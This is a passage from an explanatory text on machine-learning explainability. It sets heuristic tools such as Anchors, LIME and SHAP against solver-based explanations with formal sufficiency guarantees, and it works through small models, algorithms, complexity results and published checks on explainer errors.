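Computing a rule's precision exactly is not feasible for an arbitrary model, so Anchors gives a statistical guarantee: P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. With the paper's settings, τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the procedure should have at least a 95% chance of returning a rule whose precision is at least 95%.

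The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In the three-feature model, "x1 = 1" has 75% precision and fails, while "x3 = 1" has 100% precision and passes. Sampling many candidate rules heavily would be slow, so Anchors uses a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options with few samples. At each step, the algorithm samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and the rival that could still turn out to be better, until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Anchors keeps the ten best rules at each length, extends them, and returns the passing rule with the highest coverage, which is the share of inputs from D to which the rule applies.

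The 95% threshold allows exceptions. In the earlier bank example, fixing two features left 32 possible applicants. If all 32 are equally likely and the model rejects 31 of them, the rule has 96.9% precision and meets the threshold, although the two features are not sufficient. A higher threshold allows fewer exceptions, but the Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors may then fail to find a suitable rule.

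The guarantee also depends on D. For tables, Anchors keeps the values named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real record. For text, it swaps in similar words, and for images, it covers the remaining patches with another picture. An input that D never produces cannot count as an exception to the rule. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied their rules to separate test data, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across nine combinations of model and dataset, and was below 95% in two.

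Because rules can have exceptions, two rules with opposite predictions can apply to the same person. In a story from *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022), a bank approves Bessie's loan and refuses Clive's, but gives both the same reasons: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50K and 70K. Sufficient sets cannot conflict this way, because the same values cannot force both an approval and a refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that rules can conflict but consider it unlikely, and they suggest a stricter threshold if it happens.

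Anchors does not guarantee minimal size either. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described an earlier version that aimed for the shortest rule above the threshold but added conditions greedily, because an exact search was infeasible. The 2018 version maximises coverage instead, which usually favours short rules but not always. For example, a rule with two independent conditions that each hold for 90% of people covers 81% of them, far more than a rule with a single condition that holds for 10%.

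Anchors' rules can become long near a decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and Anchors returned a rule with nine of the 12 possible conditions. The search does not establish whether all nine were necessary.

### From scores to a short list

Anchors returns a definite set of features. SHAP scores every feature, and LIME scores as many as the user requests, so someone has to decide how many to show. A common approach is to rank the features by the size of their scores and keep the top few.

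This can fail even when the scores are exact. One example is a model that outputs 1 when (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) holds, applied to an instance where all four features are 1. The features play interchangeable roles, so their Shapley values are equal. The pair x1 and x2 is enough to force the output, and so is the pair x3 and x4. The other four pairs are not enough, but the scores do not distinguish them from the two that are.

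The ranking can also put the wrong feature first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a model with four yes/no features that outputs 1 only when x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. For the instance (0,0,0,0), the output is 0. The only subset-minimal explanation is {x2,x3,x4}, because while those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever x1 is. Yet x1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, and the others have −0.120 each, so x1 ranks first by absolute size. The top one, two or three features are therefore insufficient. All four together are sufficient, but x1 is superfluous.

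### Do exact Shapley values mislead?

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one subset-minimal explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality described earlier, an irrelevant feature also appears in no minimal contrastive set, so it is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. They argue that a measure of importance should give irrelevant features a score of zero and relevant features a nonzero score. Exact Shapley values can violate both requirements, so approximating them more accurately would not solve the problem.

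The smallest example, from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), has two features and a numerical output. The instance is (1,1).

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x1 = 1 forces the output to be 1, so {x1} is the only subset-minimal explanation and x2 is irrelevant. We compute the Shapley values from the average output, which is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1.25 with x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x1 first adds 0.25 and fixing it second subtracts 0.25, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Fixing x2 first adds 0.5 and fixing it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The irrelevant feature x2 therefore has the only nonzero Shapley value, even though x1 is the only feature that matters for keeping or changing the output.

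Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 99.67% of the functions, at least one instance had an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first. A function counts if just one of its 16 instances is affected, so the problem is less frequent for single predictions. Across all 1,048,544 instances, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most 10% and ranked first in about 0.2%.

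Small artificial functions may not be representative, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 instances of a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and in 82 of 486 instances of a textbook tree for judging ripeness. Both trees are still small, and the calculation assumed that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, which is not true of real patients.

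Huang and Marques-Silva report and reject a more fundamental objection, that Shapley values and sufficient sets explain different things. Shapley values divide up the difference between the output and the average output, which are 1 and 0.75 in the two-feature example. A sufficient set identifies what keeps the output at 1. If we replace the output with 1 when it equals 1 and with 0 otherwise, then recompute the Shapley values, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0, which agrees with the logical analysis.

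That change does not help with the four-feature example, where the output is already a yes/no answer. But the score of x1 can be interpreted there too. The output can be 1 only when x1 = 0, so fixing x1 = 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive score reflects this push towards 1, although the model's output was 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the sign does not solve the problem, because x1 is not needed either to keep the output at 0 or to change it. Also, in 11.65% of the four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

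Huang and Marques-Silva also point to a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko advocated Shapley values for explanations and claimed that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the paper did not formally define "influence". The objection therefore succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, since the scores correctly divide up the difference between the prediction and the average. It does not justify using the scores to select the reasons for a decision, because a lender that dropped every feature with a score of zero could drop the one fact that forced the refusal.

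### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, attributes the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, not to Shapley values themselves. Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a logical test, setting v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The table compares the two kinds of score for the examples so far.

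| Model | Feature | Shapley value of the output | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | x1 | 0 | 1 |
| | x2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three features | x3 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| | x1, x2 | 0.08 each | 0.17 each |
| Four features | x1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| | x2, x3, x4 | −0.12 each | 0.33 each |

The corrected scores still do not determine which features to keep. All three features in the three-feature model are relevant, so the two highest-scoring features still include one that isn't needed. In the model (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), all four features again get equal scores.

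Computing the new scores requires deciding whether each set of features is sufficient, which is hard for complex models. For these models, a tool called nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set passes if no input in the sample contradicts it, but an input outside the sample still could. The tool also estimates the Shapley values by sampling, using an algorithm that bounds the error.

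Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. They found essentially no correlation between the two tools, but the results vary more than that conclusion suggests. Average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset about irises, at least 0.5 on two other small datasets, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. An image has hundreds of pixels, many of them similar, so two reasonable methods could easily choose different top fives. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, but SHAP was faster on the iris data.

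### Why people use these tools

Speed is one reason to use these heuristic methods. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network. Anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes for the examples in its paper.

The tools also need no access to a model's internals, so nobody has to translate the model into logic. A company that can only submit inputs to a rented model could still explain its predictions. The same code works for different tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchors to loan decisions, machine translation and questions about photographs.

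For some purposes an explanation doesn't need to be sufficient or minimal. In the LIME paper, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer only needed to see a suspicious word on LIME's list to discover this fault.

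SHAP's popularity also encourages further use. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 defence of SHAP that acknowledges its limitations but cites its demonstrated effectiveness, its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity does not show that a method is rigorous, and they call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

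Because these tools work without the model's internals, they need data that resemble the inputs the model will receive. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the training data may be unavailable, unrepresentative or out of date. If a hospital's patients have changed since it collected the data, a precision of 95% on the old records may not hold for its current patients.

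## How is an explanation with a guarantee computed?

Methods that guarantee sufficiency work from a description of the model, not from a sample of its outputs. They translate the model into constraints, fix some features at their values in the input being explained, and use a solver to search for an input that satisfies every constraint but that the model assigns to a different class. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the fixed features are sufficient. The methods repeat this test with different fixed features until they find a subset-minimal or a smallest explanation. The running time depends mainly on the type of model, because a single test can require anything from a short sum to a very long search.

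### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The three-feature model from earlier outputs y = 1 when x3 OR (x1 AND x2) holds. A SAT solver decides whether a set of true/false conditions has a solution, and it needs the conditions in a simple standard form. The translation therefore introduces an extra variable, a, for "x1 AND x2" and describes the model with six conditions:

- if a = 1, then x1 = 1
- if a = 1, then x2 = 1
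- if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then a = 1
- if x3 = 1, then y = 1
- if a = 1, then y = 1
- if y = 1, then x3 = 1 or a = 1

To test whether {x1} is sufficient at the instance (1,1,1), we add x1 = 1 and y = 0. Since y = 0, both x3 and a must be 0. Since a = 0 and x1 = 1, x2 must also be 0. These values satisfy all six conditions, so (1,0,0) is a counterexample and {x1} is not sufficient. To test {x3}, we add x3 = 1 and y = 0. The fourth condition then requires y = 1, which contradicts y = 0, so {x3} is sufficient.

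The second test covered all four inputs with x3 = 1 without checking them one by one. With 50 free yes/no features, there are more than a quadrillion inputs, too many to run through the model, but a solver may still find a contradiction quickly.

In their 2018 paper on abduction, Ignatiev and colleagues state the test in general form. Let C be the held feature values, M the constraints that describe the model, and E the prediction. The features in C are sufficient exactly when

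C ∧ M ∧ ¬E has no solution.

The approach works for any model that can be written as constraints a solver can handle, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Translating a neural network

A neural network involves arithmetic as well as logic, so Ignatiev and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their networks consisted of ReLU units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

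That last step is not linear. An encoding by Fischetti and Jo (2018) gets around this by splitting the total into an output y and a remainder s, with a switch z that can only be 0 or 1:

total = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

Suppose the total is 2x1 − x2 − 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 it equals 1, and the constraints allow only y = 1 and s = 0. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 it equals −2, which gives y = 0 and s = 2. Without the switch, the constraints would also allow y = 4 and s = 3 for a total of 1, and the solver could return outputs that the network never produces.

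*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* includes a network small enough to check by hand. Its single unit computes x1 + x2 − 0.5, where both inputs are 0 or 1, and the network predicts class 1 when the output y is positive. The instance (1,0) therefore gets class 1. To test whether x1 = 1 is sufficient for this prediction, we look for an input with x1 = 1 and y = 0. The first constraint, x1 + x2 − 0.5 = y − s with s ≥ 0, then becomes x2 + 0.5 = −s. This has no solution because the left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 0, so {x1} is sufficient. If we instead hold x2 = 0, the input (0,0) satisfies all the constraints with y = 0 and s = 0.5, so {x2} is not sufficient.

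Larger networks have a switch for every unit, so twenty units have about a million combinations of settings. The solver has to rule out most of them in groups to finish in reasonable time. Many networks end with a softmax step, which turns the outputs into probabilities. The translation can leave this step out because it doesn't change which output is largest.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the MILP solver with an SMT solver, which combines true/false logic with arithmetic. They used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, trained on 12 datasets with between 9 and 32 features. The MILP solver averaged less than a second per subset-minimal explanation on every dataset. The SMT solver averaged up to five seconds and failed to finish one of the datasets within half an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues describe the MILP solver as consistently better, although the SMT solver did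 better on two datasets in their results.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a subset-minimal explanation is a deletion algorithm:

1. Hold every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Choose a feature that you haven't tried yet. Ask the oracle whether the prediction could change if you freed it and kept holding the others that you haven't freed.
3. If the prediction cannot change, free the feature permanently. If it can, keep holding it.
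4. Stop after trying every feature once. The features you still hold are the explanation.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* uses a textbook model that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. An animal with gills is not a dolphin. An animal without gills is a dolphin if it has many teeth. If it has few teeth, it is a dolphin unless its length is 4. The possible lengths are 3, 4 and 5. The animal to explain has no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, and the model classifies it as a dolphin.

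| Feature tried | Input with a different class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gills | gills, few teeth, beak, length 5 | hold |
| Teeth | none | free |
| Beak | none | free |
| Length | no gills, few teeth, beak, length 4 | hold |

The explanation is that the animal has no gills and a length of 5. It is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only after the oracle has proved that the remaining fixed features guarantee the prediction. It is also subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it. The algorithm kept the gills because some input matched the other fixed features but got a different prediction. That input still matches the rest of the explanation after later steps free more features, so the gills are still needed. The same holds for every feature that the algorithm keeps.

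The number of oracle calls equals the number of features, 4 for the dolphin and 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The calls can be slow, so the total time is hard to predict from this count.

The algorithm is more likely to remove the features it tries early, because more of the other features are still there to guarantee the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues saw this with networks trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. When they tried removing pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation consisted of pixels in the lower part of the image. It was correct, but it didn't show a person why the image was a 1. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, produced different explanations of the same prediction.

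None of the orders shown gave an explanation in the shape of a 1. The strokes of a 1 often lie within the area that a 3 covers, so bright pixels there cannot rule out a 3. An explanation that rules out a 3 has to include some background pixels.

The order can also be chosen deliberately, for example by a bank that tries to free the features applicants cannot change, such as age, before the ones they can. The explanation would still be subset-minimal, and it would be more likely to include something an applicant could act on.

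### Finding the smallest explanation

Trying every possible order would eventually produce a smallest explanation, but ten features already have more than three million orders. The method that Ignatiev and colleagues use relies on the duality described earlier, by which a sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive set. It collects contrastive sets one at a time:

1. Start with an empty collection of contrastive sets.
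2. Propose the smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every set in the collection.
3. Ask the oracle whether the proposal is sufficient. If it is, stop.
4. If it isn't, the oracle returns a counterexample. Add the features on which it differs from the instance to the collection as a new contrastive set, and return to step 2.

The three-feature model at (1,1,1) can take three rounds:

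| Round | Contrastive sets collected | Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | empty set | (0,1,0) |
| 2 | {x1,x3} | {x1} | (1,0,0) |
| 3 | {x1,x3} and {x2,x3} | {x3} | none |

The result is a smallest explanation because no smaller set shares a feature with every collected set. For the same reason, an interrupted search gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation. If the current proposal has six features and fails, the smallest explanation has at least six.

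In the first round, the oracle could have returned (0,0,0), which differs from the instance on all three features. That contrastive set would have been less useful, because a proposal satisfies it by including any one of them. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, pointed out that one can first reduce a counterexample to a minimal set of changes. Smaller sets rule out more proposals, and the paper's improved algorithm could save an exponential number of rounds over its predecessor.

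Even so, some models require a very large number of rounds. Suppose a model has 20 yes/no features and outputs 1 when at least ten of them are 1, and all 20 are 1 in the instance being explained. A set of features is then sufficient exactly when it contains at least ten. Every counterexample leaves at most nine features unchanged, so it can rule out at most one proposal of nine features. The algorithm must rule out all 167,960 such proposals before it proposes ten features. With 30 features and a threshold of 15, it must rule out over 145 million proposals of 14 features.

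The deletion algorithm would need only 20 oracle calls for the first of these models and would return a smallest explanation, which has ten features. But it would not prove that nine features are too few, and most of the extra work goes into that proof.

This difference also appears in complexity theory. To find an explanation of at most k features, a method has to search for a set of features that has no counterexample, and checking each candidate set requires another search. Some solvers accept such nested problems directly. In the 2016 experiments, which used general abduction problems rather than classifiers, a version built on one of these solvers solved none of the test cases. Splitting the problem into many simple questions worked much better.

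For the small networks in the 2018 experiments, the hitting-set method explained every instance within the half-hour limit on nine of the 12 datasets. It did not find a smallest explanation for any digit image within an hour. A later section covers how much shorter the smallest explanations are when a solver finds them.

### Linear models: sorting is enough

The model that counts to ten is linear, and linear models require no search. For example, a linear model might have four features that can each be 0 or 1, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1. It adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and predicts class 1 when the sum exceeds 4. In the instance being explained, all four features are 1, so the sum is 11. Since a freed feature could be 0, the lowest possible sum is the total weight of the features still held fixed. The table shows the deletion algorithm run in two orders.

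| Order | Weight tried | Lowest possible sum if freed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 1 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | free |
| | 2 | 5 + 3 = 8 | free |
| | 3 | 5 | free |
| | 5 | 0 | hold |
| Largest first | 5 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | free |
| | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | hold |
| | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | hold |
| | 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | free |

Freeing the features with the smallest weights first leaves only the feature with weight 5, while freeing that feature first leaves the two with weights 3 and 2. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but only the first has the fewest features possible.

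Freeing the features with the smallest weights first is always the best order for a linear model. The sum of 11 is 7 above the threshold, and each freed feature reduces that margin by its weight. The aim is to free as many features as possible while keeping their total weight below 7. If the three smallest weights add up to 7 or more, so do any other three.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proved this for linear models in general. Freeing a feature can worsen the sum by at most the difference between the feature's contribution in the instance and its worst possible contribution. A feature already at its worst value can be freed without worsening the sum, however large its weight. Choosing items under a limit on their total size is a hard problem when the items differ in value, but here every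 feature adds exactly one to the length of the explanation. It is therefore enough to sort the features by this difference, which takes time proportional to n log n for n features.

The result also covers naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature for each class and predict the class with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. In an example from the paper, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of four stations. One listener likes the first and third stations and dislikes the other two, and the model predicts "young" by a margin of 2.56. Freeing the four features individually can lower this margin by up to 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, respectively. Freeing the third and fourth together lowers it by at most 2.49, so the prediction cannot change, but freeing either of the others could change it.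 The explanation is therefore that the listener likes the first station and dislikes the second.

Shih and colleagues' earlier method for naive Bayes classifiers could take exponential time and memory. Marques-Silva and colleagues' method can list further explanations one after another, with only a short computation before each.

Some linear models make no prediction when the score falls between two thresholds. A clinic might use such a model to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends the sorting method to these models. When the model does predict a class, sorting still works, with the nearer threshold replacing the usual boundary.

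Explaining why the model declined is harder, because the held features must keep the score above the lower threshold and below the upper one. Freeing a feature can use up some of the margin on both sides. One feature may be cheap on the lower side and expensive on the upper side, and another the reverse, so no single ranking is right. Fernandes and Rocha give each feature j a variable zⱼ, equal to 1 if the explanation holds it and 0 if not, and solve

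minimise Σ zⱼ, subject to: highest possible score ≤ t₊ and lowest possible score ≥ t₋.

Here t₊ and t₋ are the two thresholds. Both extreme scores are linear in the variables zⱼ, so a standard integer programming solver can handle the problem. The problem is NP-hard, but the solver was fast in tests on ten datasets with 4 to 784 features. Average times ranged from 1.5 to 167 milliseconds when the model declined to answer and from 1.4 to 23 milliseconds when it answered. An earlier method, which calls a solver once per feature and guarantees only subset-minimality, averaged between about 0.2 and 68 seconds. On seven of the ten datasets, explanations for declining were longer on average than explanations for answering, probably because they have to satisfy two limits instead of one.

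### Which models are cheap to explain

The deletion algorithm is fast whenever a single sufficiency test is fast. The table shows what the test involves for several types of model.

| Model | How to test whether the held features are sufficient | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, naive Bayes | Add up the worst contributions of the free features | One sum |
| Decision tree | Look for a leaf with another class whose path agrees with the held values | One pass through the tree |
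| Monotonic classifier | Set all free features to their lowest values, then to their highest | Two runs of the model |
| Nearest neighbour | Copy the free features from each training example of another class | One run per example |
| Random forest, neural network | Search the possible inputs | Hard in the worst case |

In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf is a list of feature tests. A set of features held at the instance's values is sufficient if every path to another class conflicts with at least one of those values. The features tested on the instance's own path are always sufficient, but some of them may be unnecessary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a tree trained on tic-tac-toe positions in which one path tests five squares, although two of them already force the prediction. Checking sufficiency is this easy only if each node tests a single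 feature.

A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. In an example from the same tutorial, a student's final score is the larger of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. All marks run from 0 to 10. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in homework and 0 in the project scores 9.5 and gets an A. We can free a mark, meaning let it take any value, if the student still gets an A with that mark at 0, because A is the top grade and higher marks can't lower it. The project mark is already 0, so we can free it. Setting homework to 0 gives a score of exactly 9, which is still an A, so we can free homework too. Freeing the exam could then lower the score to 3, and freeing the quiz could lower it to 6, so the explanation consists of the quiz and exam marks.

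*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) shows that finding one explanation this way takes time linear in the classifier's running time. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so the classifier doesn't have to be translated into constraints.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority class of the k most similar training examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows that how hard a sufficiency test is depends on k and on how the classifier measures similarity. If the classifier counts the features that differ, or adds up the differences, the test is easy for k = 1, because copying the free features from an example of another class brings the input as close to that example as possible relative to the competing examples. From k = 3 upwards, the input has to be close to at least two such examples at once, and the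 test becomes hard. With straight-line distance, the test stays easy for any fixed k.

A random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees. Each tree is easy to analyse, but the vote makes the forest hard to analyse, because any logic puzzle made of n conditions, each requiring at least one of several statements to be true, can be turned into a forest. One tree per condition votes 1 if the condition holds, and n − 1 more trees always vote 0. The forest then outputs 1 only if all n conditions hold, so deciding whether it ever outputs 1 also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. This makes the problem NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in polynomial time. The same is true of neural networks.

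These results concern the worst case, and solvers often do better on models that people train in practice. Marques-Silva reports that modern solvers with careful encodings can explain fairly complex tree ensembles. Progress on neural networks has been slower, and a later section covers how large the networks can be.

Finding a smallest explanation can be hard even when finding a subset-minimal one is easy. Barceló and colleagues proved this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, although for k = 1 their solver-based methods computed explanations in under two minutes with hundreds of features and thousands of training examples. *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2022) proved it for monotonic networks whose units switch abruptly between two values. Unusually, both kinds of explanation are easy to compute for linear models.

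### What the guarantee rests on

A proof of sufficiency is about the constraints, so it applies to the model only if the constraints and the model agree on every input. They can easily disagree on ties. In the linear example, the model predicts class 1 when the sum exceeds 4. If a programmer wrote "at least 4" in the constraints, the features with weights 3 and 1 would wrongly pass as sufficient. When the other two features are 0, the sum is exactly 4 and the model predicts the other class. Fernandes and Rocha's paper contains a mismatch of this kind. Their model gives a positive answer only for scores above the upper threshold, but their test for explanations of positive answers also allows a score equal to the threshold.

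In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Izza and colleagues reported that many explanations from PyXAI, a software library that explains tree-based models, were not sufficient or not minimal. PyXAI's developers acknowledged one bug in their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. When the vote among a forest's trees was tied, the library applied the wrong rule, which made some of its explanations incorrect. Version 1.1.1 addresses the problem, according to PyXAI's *Release Notes*.

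The developers attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. Suppose a model approves a medicine for patients who are over 5 and either unvaccinated or no older than 30. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the exact age alone guarantees approval, so the only subset-minimal set of features is {age}. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions inside the trees and can return "over 5 and unvaccinated". Vaccination status is superfluous under the definition based on feature values, but including it lets the explanation cover unvaccinated patients of 40 or 70, which "aged 25" does not. Users therefore need to know which definition a tool's guarantee refers to.

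Arithmetic can also cause errors, because MILP solvers usually work with rounded numbers and accept a constraint that holds to within a small tolerance, often about a millionth. In the grading example, freeing the homework mark left a score of exactly 9. A program that computed 8.9999999 would have kept homework in the explanation unnecessarily. An error in the other direction could hide a counterexample and make an insufficient set look sufficient.

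Published results sometimes contain signs of such problems. For declined cases in a heart disease dataset, Fernandes and Rocha report that their smallest explanations average 6.84 features, while those of the older method average 6.61. A smallest explanation cannot be longer than another sufficient set for the same case, so either one of the programs made mistakes or the two did not solve quite the same problem. Fernandes and Rocha do not comment on the difference.

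A counterexample from a solver is easy to check, because anyone can run the model on that input and see whether the class changes. Sufficiency depends on the solver's report that no counterexample exists, which can't be checked this way because there is no input to run. To verify a finished explanation of five features, a user would need five counterexamples, one for each feature, and a single proof that the five together are sufficient.

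One way to make that proof trustworthy is to verify the explainer itself. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that algorithms for explaining monotonic classifiers are correct, and then extracted working code from the proofs. These algorithms run the classifier directly, which avoids translation errors, but the classifier must actually be monotonic. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) left the verification of explainers for other models to future research. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) later certified the listing of multiple explanations, again for monotonic classifiers.

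For neural networks, researchers have concentrated on having the solver output a proof that a separate program can check. If a bug in the solver leads to a faulty proof, the checker can catch it. Such proofs can be very long, and existing tools cannot produce them when the solver simplifies the network to run faster. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes unfinished work on a proof in two parts. One part shows that the required property holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that whatever holds for the simplified network also holds for the original. Even a checked proof applies only to the network the solver received, so someone still has to confirm that this is the network in use.

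## How often do heuristic explanations fail when checked against the model?

LIME and Anchors often name features that are not sufficient to guarantee the prediction. In the first such test, in 2019, each tool's explanations were insufficient for more than 60% of about 15,500 predictions. However, the solver searching for counterexamples could combine feature values freely, including in ways that describe people who cannot exist. When researchers excluded such combinations in 2022, about two thirds of the failures for Anchors disappeared, but more than a quarter of its rules were still insufficient.

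### Validating, repairing and trimming

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, presented a tool called XPlainer that checks a finished explanation against the model. A single solver call, of the kind described in the previous section, settles whether the explanation is sufficient. The next step depends on the answer:

- If the solver finds a counterexample, the explanation is optimistic, meaning that it is not sufficient. XPlainer then repairs it. It runs the deletion algorithm on the whole instance, but tries to free the features outside the explanation first, so the features that the heuristic chose are more likely to stay.
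- If there is no counterexample, XPlainer tries to trim the explanation by running the deletion algorithm on the named features only. If it can drop any of them, the explanation was pessimistic, meaning sufficient but with redundant features.
- If it can't drop any, the explanation is realistic, meaning sufficient and subset-minimal.

Trimming is usually quick because it starts from a few features instead of all of them. Repair takes one solver call per feature of the instance, and it may not find the correct explanation closest to the original. Finding the closest one can be much harder, so Ignatiev and colleagues used an approximate method.

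### The pit viper and the toad

Their example model sorts animals into seven classes using boosted trees, which are small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. This simplified version has one tree per class, and each tree contains one yes/no test.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
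| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

A pit viper is venomous and has a tail and a backbone, but no feathers, legs, fins or milk. Its score for "reptile" is 0.0290 and all its other scores are negative, so the model classifies it as a reptile. Anchors explained this with four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. (The paper lists the viper as toothless.)

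The model does not use hair or teeth, so those two features cannot affect any prediction. The other two, the absence of milk and fins, are not enough to guarantee the prediction "reptile". The same dataset contains a toad, which also has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad scores 0.0079 for "amphibian" because it has no tail, and only −0.0445 for "reptile" because it isn't venomous, so the model classifies it as an amphibian.

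The weights also set a minimum length for a correct explanation. If we leave the feathers free, the animal could have them and score 0.2853 for "bird", which is more than "reptile" can ever score. The same happens with the number of legs, the fins, the backbone and the milk, because each of the corresponding classes can score at least 0.1088. Every sufficient set must therefore include all five features.

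The remaining two features are the tail and the venom. An animal without a tail scores 0.0079 for "amphibian", which is higher than its score for "reptile" only if the animal isn't venomous. Fixing either feature at the viper's value rules this out, so an explanation needs one of them but not both. There are therefore exactly two subset-minimal explanations. Both have six features, so the Anchors rule, which has fewer, is wrong.

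XPlainer returned the repaired rule that includes the tail. This rule keeps "no milk" and "no fins" from the original, drops the conditions on hair and teeth, and adds the four missing features.

The Anchors rule also fails for most of the inputs it covers. It leaves five of the model's seven questions open, which gives 32 combinations of answers, and the model predicts "reptile" for only three of them. Many of the 32 combinations, such as those with feathers and six legs, match no real animal, but the toad is a real counterexample.

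The model classifies a bear as a mammal, and the milk feature alone is sufficient for that prediction because its score of 0.3615 is higher than any other class can reach. An explanation that named both milk and hair would be pessimistic, and trimming would remove hair.

### Results on five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues then tested LIME and Anchors on larger boosted-tree models, with 50 trees per class. The five datasets concern people's incomes (*adult*), bad loans (*lending*), reoffending after prison (*recidivism*), defendants' risk of reoffending (*compas*) and credit risk (*german*). They used both tools to explain the prediction for every distinct instance, and checked each explanation with XPlainer.

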